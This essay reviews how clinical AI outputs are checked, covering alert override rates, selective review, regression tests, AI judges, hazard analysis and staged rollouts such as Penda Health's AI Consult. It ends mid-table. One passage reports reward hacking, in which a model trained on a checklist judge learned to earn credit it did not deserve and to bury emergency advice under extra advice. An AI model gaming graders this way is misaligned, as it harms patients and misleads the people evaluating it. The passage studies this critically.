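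### Minutes per check and seconds per alert

Real checks can take several minutes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated patient record. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, the 17 clinicians with complete data spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the patient's chart without AI summaries and 3 minutes 4 seconds with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking one suggestion against a full record could therefore take twice as long as these clinicians' entire chart review. Checking is still usually faster than doing the work from scratch. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, reviewing an AI-drafted leaflet took 5.1 minutes, and rewriting one without AI took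 18.5.

If a seven-minute check counts as a loss of 0.3 units and the harm from a wrong suggestion counts as 100, that harm is equivalent to losing about 40 hours of a doctor's time. A major bleed is surely worse than that, which suggests that 0.3 is too high for seven minutes. But a doctor with a full waiting room has no spare minutes, so the loss from checking is really whatever the next patient loses.

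When pop-up alerts are frequent, each one gets little attention. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a 2019 study of a health system where inpatient alerts fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages about five seconds per alert, which is enough time to dismiss it but hardly enough to check anything.

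Doctors dismiss most alerts from clinical software. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the available studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Some systems have higher override rates. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, of which staff overrode 98%. In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, clinicians saw six or seven alerts per encounter and acted on about 15%.

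A high override rate doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. If 95% of alerts are irrelevant, a careful doctor should override 95% of them. The share of overrides that were inappropriate matters more, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates of it ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. The usual explanation for inappropriate overrides is alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts regardless of their content because there are too many or most are irrelevant. Alert fatigue is very plausible, but nobody knows how much harm it does. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined the condition measurably. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

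Khan and Schnipper's interviews with 22 staff at a Boston hospital help explain why the alerts accumulate. Committee members described a strong fear of missed safety events and failed inspections, and much more tolerance for false alarms. One information systems employee considered an alert "really good" if doctors accepted it 20% of the time. A committee that approves a new alert can easily picture the mistake it might prevent, but not the attention it takes away from all the others. The formula should therefore count any fall in the catch rate of later checks against the check that causes it.

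Specific alerts can still work well. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings based on a patient's genes, or 63%. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports that an alert for sinusitis raised the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%, although doctors took a median of only seven seconds to respond to it.

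### Checking only the riskiest cases

Checking everything is wasteful for the tool that is wrong 0.5% of the time, but its errors may cluster. Suppose a flag picks out the riskiest tenth of suggestions and that tenth contains half the errors. The error rate among flagged suggestions is then 2.5%, and each check prevents 1.63 units of harm at a cost of 0.54. For 1,000 suggestions, the totals are:

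| Policy | Harm from uncaught errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Check everything | 175 | 549 | 724 |
| Check the flagged tenth | 338 | 54 | 392 |

Real errors can cluster this much. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decide whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy. This is a research task, so mistakes would distort a study rather than injure a patient. About 11% of the decisions involved either a transplant or one drug combination that doctors often pause and restart, but these accounted for 27 of the 56 errors.

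The researchers then simulated several ways of choosing which patients a clinician should review. Their method grouped similar decisions and estimated each group's error rate from how often clinicians had overturned the AI in that group. When a group had few reviews, the estimate relied mainly on how consistently clinicians decided that type of case. Clinicians first reviewed the patients with the least reliable decisions, and each review updated the estimates. To reduce the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5%, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients with this method, 62.2% when they followed the AI's stated confidence, and 81.9% when they chose at random. If they could have identified the errors perfectly, they would have had to review 29.8%.

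Disagreement between two AI systems can also help identify statements that need checking. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts examined 100 statements about heart disease that an automatic checker had accepted. Statements that a second AI judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones, though these rates come from only five errors. The errors were also fairly small, such as a heart-rate limit of 175 beats a minute where the guideline gives 170. If we count such an error as a loss of 10 units instead of 100, the break-even error rate is 8%, and only the disputed statements are worth a doctor's time.

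A flag based on risk alone can still send doctors to the wrong cases. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a case's priority for review should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and how long the review would take.

Many clinicians already check selectively, but how much they check may depend on how much they trust the tool. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who regularly used AI to draft clinical documents. These users said they checked an average of 70% of drafts line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

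The errors that a flag misses may be especially hard to catch. In the CORA study by Chanda and colleagues, flagging every answer that lacked an apparently supporting citation would have flagged about a fifth of the questions, including about 13 of the 24 wrong answers. The other 11 looked well supported, and doctors seldom resisted such answers. A hospital that tells its staff to be less careful with unflagged suggestions should expect to catch almost none of the errors among them.

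### Unknown error rates and shared mistakes

A hospital can use the formula only if it knows how often its tool is wrong, and low error rates are hard to establish. Lijo points out that the number of audited cases needed, all of them correct, is roughly three divided by the error rate the hospital wants to rule out. To be 95% confident that a tool is below the 0.84% break-even, a hospital would need about 355 thoroughly checked suggestions with no mistakes. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about one time in six. The audit also has to be more thorough than an ordinary check, because a check that misses a third of errors makes the tool look better than it is. A hospital that audits flagged suggestions also needs to audit a random sample of the rest to learn their error rate.

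The error rate can also change without anyone noticing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that they were told was 96% accurate. It was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% of them reported afterwards, without being prompted, that they had noticed the AI's decline. Half of the participants had classified each recording alone before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of those first answers stayed stable, so they must have changed some correct answers after seeing the AI's.

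On the first ten recordings, the participants were right 81% of the time and the AI alone was right 90% of the time, so human checking introduced more mistakes than it removed. When a tool is usually right, people can easily reject more correct suggestions than wrong ones, because there are so many more correct ones to reject.

Overestimating a tool's accuracy is riskier than underestimating it. In Lijo's calculations, believing that a tool is ten times as accurate as it is can waste nearly five times as much as the opposite mistake. Lijo also had an AI reviewer check figures in company briefs. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. Doctors may react less strongly to a misstated error rate.

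A good catch rate also requires the checker to be right where the AI is wrong. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) describes two language models that each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly. When they reviewed a third model's answers to the same questions, one finished with 51 more correct answers than the other. So a reviewer's accuracy when working alone is a poor predictor of how many of another's mistakes it will catch. The same must be true of doctors, who may struggle with the same cases the AI gets wrong. Doctors' catch rates remain poorly known. Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

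### Can an average justify leaving a patient unchecked?

Suppose the tool really is wrong 0.5% of the time, and a doctor follows the formula and accepts a suggestion unchecked. If that suggestion is wrong and the patient bleeds, she would take little comfort in knowing that the policy was best on average.

The policy is defensible because doctors' time is limited, and minutes spent confirming one patient's correct dose are taken from another patient. Before anyone knows whose suggestion will be wrong, every patient has a better chance if doctors check where they are most likely to find an error. Hospitals already work this way when they don't have a second radiologist read every X-ray.

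But that defence assumes that patients face similar risks, and often they don't. In the myeloma study, the AI was wrong about 3 of 488 routine switches to a different class of drug, but about 27 of the 85 decisions in the two difficult groups. The average error rate across all these decisions doesn't reflect the risk in either the routine or the difficult cases. If a hospital has no way to flag patients with unusual histories, those patients will bear most of the errors, and they could fairly object that the policy was never in their interest.

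The doctor may also be able to learn something the average leaves out. The woman on warfarin looks routine in the dosing software's incomplete record, which doesn't show her antibiotic, and a flag built on the same record would miss her too. The average may justify not reading her whole record, but the doctor should still ask whether she has started any new medicines. That takes about ten seconds, or about 0.007 units at the rate used for the seven-minute check. Even if the question exposed only a tenth of all dosing errors, it would be worth asking with any tool that was wrong more than about once in 1,400 doses.

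## Can clinical AI be tested before release the way software is?

A doctor who asks about new medicines may catch a mistake the software has made, but developers would rather find it before release. Software engineers ordinarily use tests with a known right answer, regression tests, code review and automated grading. All of these work best when somebody can say what the program should have done, which is often difficult in medicine.

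### Tests with a known right answer

A programmer who writes code to convert pounds to kilograms also writes a test that enters 40 and checks that the result is about 18.1. A computer can run thousands of such tests in minutes, and one failure can block a release. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that this testing assumes the same input always produces the same output. That assumption fails for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time.

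Repeating the same test mostly solves the problem of dangerous answers that appear only some of the time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 20 attempts on average, a single test has a 95% chance of missing it, but 59 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The tester still has to recognise the dangerous answer, which requires somebody to know what a good answer looks like.

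Comparing a model's text with a doctor's doesn't work well as a test. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tried to score AI advice automatically against what clinicians had written about the same patients. The clinicians' reports were short, full of local abbreviations and laid out differently, so sound advice could look nothing like what the clinicians wrote. The study dropped automatic scoring, and three clinicians graded the answers by hand.

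### What a rule can check

Some parts of an AI suggestion have a known right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a preset rule can verify, such as dose arithmetic, from what a person has to interpret, such as whether a note captured what mattered in a visit.

Suppose a model suggests 10 ml of paracetamol syrup for a child who weighs 18 kg, and the hospital's limit is 15 mg per kilogram per dose, or 270 mg. The syrup comes in two strengths. At 120 mg per 5 ml, the child would get 240 mg, which is within the limit, but at 250 mg per 5 ml, the child would get 500 mg, nearly twice the limit. A few lines of code can check the dose, and testers can try that code on every plausible combination of weight, strength and volume, so software testing works as well here as it does for a bank.

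But the rule relies on the recorded weight being correct. If a nurse entered the child's weight in pounds, as 40, the rule treats it as 40 kilograms, so the 500 mg dose works out to 12.5 mg per kilogram and passes.

Allergy checks have the same weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and one scribe wrote down an aspirin allergy. Working from that note, a correct allergy rule would warn against giving aspirin to someone who might be having a heart attack.

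Software can use rules to check whether two drugs interact, but deciding whether the interaction matters for a particular patient often takes judgement. This probably helps explain why clinicians override about 80% of interaction alerts.

Developers can have the model put the drug, strength and dose in separate fields, so that rules can check more of each suggestion. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) recommends a similar design, with fixed rules at the core, a language model to interpret context and people to review the riskiest cases. The design is sensible, but the article reports no trial of it, and all three authors are affiliated with the company healthPrecision.

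### When several answers are right

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has newly discovered atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. She feels well, has fallen twice this year and takes a daily aspirin out of habit. One doctor stops the aspirin and starts an anticoagulant today. Another waits two days for kidney and blood-count results before choosing a dose. A third explains the risks of stroke and bleeding, and when she declines the drug, records her decision and books another visit. Many doctors would accept any of these plans. A fourth plan that started the anticoagulant without mentioning the aspirin would needlessly raise her risk of bleeding.

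A test that accepted only the first plan would fail two reasonable ones, while a test that accepted any plan mentioning stroke prevention would pass the fourth. The usual remedy is to break the plan into items and mark each as required, forbidden or optional, much as doctors rated actions for NOHARM. This makes grading easier, but somebody still has to decide which items are required.

Earlier kinds of medical software had firmer reference standards. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients, whose predictions of death and complications could all be compared with what happened. For a model that reads photographs of the retina, the reference was the majority verdict of at least seven eye specialists. Outcomes help less in judging a treatment plan, because they show only what followed the plan the doctor chose.

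Guidelines are one substitute. Bergamaschi and colleagues started with 436 BMJ Best Practice articles, which summarise evidence and guidelines for doctors. They used AI to turn these into checklists and decision trees, and then into 3,200 test cases. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, while a stable one needs drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots. This approach covers far more conditions than experts could if they wrote each case themselves. But the researchers also built 731 cases in which the American and international editions recommend different things for the same patient. They acknowledge that doctors often have sound reasons to depart from guidelines, including the patient's wishes. Grading strictly by the guidelines might therefore penalise the third doctor for respecting the woman's decision.

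The other substitute is expert judgment, but experts disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on which urologist judged the flags. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians' ratings were within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were rating. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a group of AI models agreed with an expert panel more closely than a second expert panel did.

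Even a doctor's factual record of a consultation can be a poor standard for testing AI. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. If graded against these notes, a scribe that recorded the consultations perfectly would have lost marks wherever the notes were wrong.

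Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend treating two kinds of disagreement differently. Whether a note preserved the instruction to seek emergency care has a right answer, so if reviewers disagree, one of them has made a mistake and they should settle on an answer. Whether a note is complete enough is more open, and the fair test is whether the AI falls within the range of clinicians' judgements. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 discussion paper, similarly suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", in a passage quoted by DHInsights. That may be a low standard, because only about half of primary care doctors' unaided plans followed the guidelines in the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues. A tool could match those doctors and still leave out a great deal.

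### Regression tests

When programmers fix a fault, they usually keep the case that exposed it and rerun it after every later change, a practice called regression testing. Ordinary software stays the same until its developers change it, but a hospital's AI tool can change without anyone at the hospital touching it, because a supplier has updated the model behind it. Badagi and colleagues, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, therefore want teams to rerun their test cases continuously as well as before each release.

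Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, argues that this method transfers well to language models. Zhou lists six kinds of risk: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after updates, and misuse. A team builds a set of tests for each one. This approach is attractive because the team can often define a failure without defining the perfect answer. For the warfarin software, a tester could submit a record with a month-old medicines list. The software passes if it asks about new medicines before proposing a dose and fails if it doesn't, so nobody has to agree on the dose.

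There are good reasons to doubt that clinical AI can be tested this way, though. Zhou's own case study is of an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. It should refuse requests for a diagnosis, which is easy to test. But a tool meant to give medical advice can't pass its tests by refusing.

A repair may also fix fewer cases than it would in ordinary code, where correcting a faulty line fixes every calculation that uses it. A language model that has learned to ask about one antibiotic might still fail to ask about another, or about an herbal remedy with the same effect. Testers can write variants of each old failure, but they can only test the variants they think of.

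The right answers also go out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared American articles from December 2025 with versions from September 2026 and found enough changes in 140 topics to write 630 new test cases. A hospital that never revised its regression set would eventually mark a model wrong for following current advice.

Abou Mrad and colleagues accept that regression sets can detect the return of known failures, but warn that fixed cases can't show whether a model that grades clinical AI is still reliable on the current mix of patients. The same limit presumably applies to the clinical tool itself. Hospitals should insist on these tests, because letting an old and dangerous mistake come back is inexcusable, but they should treat a pass as evidence only about the old mistakes.

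### Code review and clinical review

In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it goes into the product. This assumes that the reviewer can tell from the code what the computer will do. Nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a language model and find the one that causes a bad dose. People can still review the material around the model, such as its instructions, the dose rules and the code that fetches the patient's medicines, and the reviewers should probably include a pharmacist. A reviewer who asked which unit the weight field used could have prevented the paracetamol mistake for every child.

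A doctor approving an AI's suggestion protects far fewer people than a code reviewer approving a change, though the two tasks look similar. An hour spent reviewing a dose rule helps everyone who later gets a dose from it, while an hour spent reviewing suggestions helps only the patients they were made for, and each new patient needs a new review. Programmers can also run tests to support their reading and can often undo a bad change, whereas a doctor can stop a patient's warfarin but can't undo a bleed it has already caused.

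Clinical review is more like code review when clinicians read a sample of outputs before release, look for patterns and report faults to the developer. If ten of 200 draft plans omit a follow-up blood test, the developer can change the AI's instructions and prevent many later omissions. The number of outputs clinicians can read limits how much they can check this way.

### AI judges

Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's documentation system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. No hospital could pay clinicians to check that much output, so developers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 134 studies that used one, 54 of them in clinical decision support.

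Some judges do well. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge graded 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an assistant that answered questions about their procedures. It agreed with physicians on 93.1% of them and correctly classified at least 90% of the right responses and at least 90% of the wrong ones. In *PatientAgentBench*, the judges' ratings of triage quality were within a point of clinicians' ratings 84% of the time, while clinicians were within a point of one another 70% of the time. *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that detected drugs wrongly included in asthma answers after human reviewers had missed them.

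Judges are much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In some pairs, they removed a fact established in the consultation from one note, and in others they added or altered a fact. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with 0.5 equivalent to chance. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Telling the judge to check for completeness helped only slightly.

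In practice, a judge doesn't have the intact note for comparison. When the best of the eight designs saw one note at a time, it was nearly useless, flagging 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appears in the note worked better, but one version still caught only 36.9% of the flawed notes, with false alarms on 6.2% of the good ones.

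These judges had to answer without reasoning first, and a judge from another model family did somewhat better, so newer or slower judges may miss less. Physicians also miss many errors. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions, but they caught other errors at about the same rate. Only the AI judges, then, seem to have particular trouble noticing missing facts, which matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

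The number of errors an AI judge confirms also depends heavily on its instructions. In their scribe audit, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 suspected errors twice, using the same evidence but different instructions. When told to reject any suspected error it could defensibly reject, the model confirmed 121, or 9.3%. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 1,023, or 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

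Neither instruction is simply wrong. A physician upheld 20 of 21 errors that had survived the audit's strict process, but also judged all nine of the rejected ones in the same sample to be genuine. A vendor who reports an error rate without the judge's instructions has therefore told a hospital very little. (The lead author works for Composo, which evaluates AI systems, but the researchers published their prompts so that others can repeat the count.)

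Other judges have been far too strict or too lenient. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge called 44% of answers unsafe, while a majority of clinicians called 6.7% unsafe. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and combining the judges did not make their verdicts more valid.

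Developers often defend a judge by citing how often it agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues use constructed examples to show what developers can miss by relying on this rate. In each row below, a judge and clinicians label 100 notes as safe or unsafe, depending on whether each note kept an instruction to seek emergency care.

| Example | Unsafe notes | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Agreement | Sensitivity |
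|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes common | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| Unsafe notes rare | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0% |
| Judge A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Judge B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 100% |

In the second row, the judge misses every unsafe note but still agrees with clinicians 90% of the time, because it correctly labels 90 notes as safe. Judge A agrees even more often by labeling every note safe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, reveals the problem. It is 0.80 in the first row, slightly below zero in the second, zero for Judge A and 0.64 for Judge B. A hospital can get most of the same information by asking how many unsafe notes the test included and how many the judge caught.

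Something similar happens with real judges. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of decision support for children's care in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when the researchers asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

### Choosing versions by a judge's score

A poor judge does more damage when a team uses its scores to decide what to release. Suppose version A of an AI scribe omits the emergency instruction in 4 of every 100 notes and makes 10 other errors. Version B omits it in 12 notes and makes 5 other errors. A judge that can't detect the omission counts 10 errors for A and 5 for B, so the team releases B. If the team then writes 50 variations of B and keeps the one that scores best, it will again favour changes that reduce the errors the judge detects while adding ones it misses.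 The team can do this without intending to, and the scores will keep improving.

Using a language model instead of experts to judge clinical texts can easily change which text is preferred. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely downloadable models as judges on German hospital documents. Replacing the expert panel with a model changed the preferred text in 41.7% of head-to-head comparisons, and the models missed 10.2% of clinical errors. They also reversed 17% to 34% of their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. These results may not apply to the strongest commercial models, but many European hospitals can't send patient records to those.

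Training a model on a judge's scores can repeatedly reward answers that the judge credits by mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to satisfy checklists for medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, three stronger models reviewed the checklist items the judge had newly credited. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. The judge often gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required point, and the model learned to give such answers.

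A stronger judge helped by keeping the share of wrong credits between 15% and 21%, but it did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original and rated the trained model lower on factual correctness. The checklists mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and longer answers with more claims included more, some of it wrong.

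*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a sharper split between checklist coverage and answer quality in medical consultations. Training raised the model's coverage of the checklist by five points but lowered the appropriateness of its answers by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The trained model also wrote four times as much. Abou Mrad and colleagues explain that the scoring added up separate items, so a model could delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Neither training study measured harm to patients.

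The usual defence is a sealed test set, a collection of cases that nobody uses during development. Once the team has chosen a new version, assessors compare it with the old one on these cases, using a pass mark set in advance. They do not know which version is which or how the judge scored each one. This comparison can reveal that a version improved only on the cases used during development.

Even with sealed cases, Version B would win again if the same judge graded them, because the judge would miss the same omissions in new notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want assessors who are independent of the judge, and random checks of the outputs the judge passed. If 2% of those outputs lacked the emergency instruction, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A clinician would still have to notice the omission, so the best method is probably to check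 each note against a list of what the patient heard.

A sealed set also can't be reused indefinitely. If a version fails and the team revises it and retests it on the same cases, the results have started to guide development. The hospital or vendor then needs fresh cases and more time from clinicians, the expense the judge was supposed to avoid. Abou Mrad and colleagues present their requirements as proposals that still need testing, but the case for an independent check is strong even if the details change.

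### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Engineers who build aircraft controls or pacemakers start with hazard analysis, before they test the finished product. They list the ways a system could hurt somebody, work out what might cause each one, and add controls. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires this work and ranks the controls in order of preference, with a safer design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and instructions to the user last. A developer who only tells doctors to verify every output is therefore using the lowest-ranked control.

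IEC 62304, first published in 2006, is a standard for developing and maintaining medical software. It sorts software into three classes by the worst harm a fault could contribute to, and requires more documentation and testing for the higher-risk classes. Ordinary software teams may also test their riskiest features most, but they rarely have to justify those choices to anyone outside the company.

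For the warfarin software, part of a hazard analysis might look like this:

| Possible cause of a dangerous dose | Control | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| The medicines list is out of date | Ask about new medicines before showing a dose | Submit a record with an old list; no dose should appear until somebody answers |
| The latest INR result is too old | Refuse to calculate a dose | Submit a result from six weeks ago |
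| The supplier has changed the model | Keep the old version until the new one passes | Try to install an untested version |

Each test has a clear right answer, even though experts might disagree about the dose. I think this is the most useful thing safety engineering adds.

 Hazard analysis turns part of a question about medical judgement into questions that ordinary software tests can answer.

However, this approach can only control hazards that somebody has thought of, and a language model can go wrong in ways that nobody listed. Alert fatigue can also defeat a control. A doctor tired of the question about new medicines may start clicking "no" without asking the patient, and the software would still pass every test in the table.

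A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a product is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Zhou points to AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning, which covers hazard analysis, data management, and evidence that the system works under realistic conditions. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires software manufacturers to produce a hazard log and a safety case, and DCB0160 places similar duties on the organisations that install the software.

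Writing a safety case can become a formality, especially when the writers want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

A good safety case makes assumptions like that easier to challenge. A safety case for the warfarin software might include the claims that its arithmetic is correct, that it prompts for new medicines and that doctors will catch most of the remaining wrong doses. Tests could support the first two claims. Supporting the third would require measuring how often doctors catch wrong doses, and in the African deployment clinicians stopped at most 42% of harmful recommendations.

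## Can clinical AI be rolled out and monitored the way software is?

A developer can't find out how often doctors catch the software's wrong doses until doctors are using it. Engineers have a similar problem with ordinary products, because real users do things that no test includes. They respond by releasing a new version gradually, watching what happens and keeping the old version ready in case they need to switch back.

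### From shadow mode to rollback

In shadow mode, a new version runs on live data and engineers record its output without showing it to users. A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users first, so that a fault affects only them. An A/B test splits users at random between two versions and compares a result the company cares about, such as sales. If something goes wrong, engineers roll back to the previous version. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), AI products need these steps because offline tests cannot fully predict how a model will behave in use.

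All four software practices have clinical counterparts. A silent trial runs a tool on live patient data without showing its output to the staff giving care. Phased introduction starts with a few wards or clinicians. A randomised trial is an A/B test that measures patients' health, and withdrawing the tool is the equivalent of rollback.

Canary releases, which try a new version on a small share of users first, are much less useful in a clinic because bad outcomes are rare and arrive late. If a network with 1,000 visits a day tried a new version on 5% of them, and that version doubled the rate of treatment failure from 2% to 4%, the network would need about 800 patients on the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Enrolling them would take 16 days, and learning how the last patients fared would take another two weeks. By then, the new version would have reached 1,500 patients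 and caused about 30 extra failures. If it doubled a rarer outcome, such as a 0.35% rate of hospital admission or death, enrolling enough patients would take about three months. An online shop that sent 50 customers a minute to a faulty payment page could detect a similar rise in failures in under half an hour and refund the affected customers.

### AI Consult in Kenya

One of the most detailed accounts of a staged release comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, sends what the clinician has typed to the language model GPT-4o at set points in the visit. The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge. Most users are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

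*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool in early 2025. Half of the clinicians could see its responses, and for the other half it ran in shadow mode. During the first month, staff watched clinicians at work and found that, with so many people using the tool at once, its replies came too slowly to be useful. Earlier tests had missed this. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average wait to under three seconds.

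Penda found a second problem through shadow mode. In the first month, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than in the shadow group, where the alerts were hidden. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good, so clinicians were either missing or ignoring them. This would have been much harder to notice without the shadow group as a baseline. After technical fixes and coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% in the shadow group.

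During that first month, before the improvement, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At the time, red alerts did not appear reliably, and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings. The model's advice was sound, so a test that graded only its answers would not have detected the tool's failure.

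A young adult in the shadow group came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and later died. AI Consult had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but only in a log that the clinician could not see. Penda was still finding out how far to trust such alerts, so hiding them was defensible. Still, a hospital planning a silent trial should decide beforehand whether someone will read the most serious alerts as they arrive, even if acting on them weakens the comparison.

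### Fewer errors, but the same outcomes?

Korom and colleagues' study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. Two physicians rating the same visit had only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

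A trial followed in 2025, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group it came from.

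The panel rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI more highly than those of officers without it. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI, whereas the raw percentages slightly favour the other group.

This can happen when the two groups work in different places. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the clinics ended up unevenly represented. One contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

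| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
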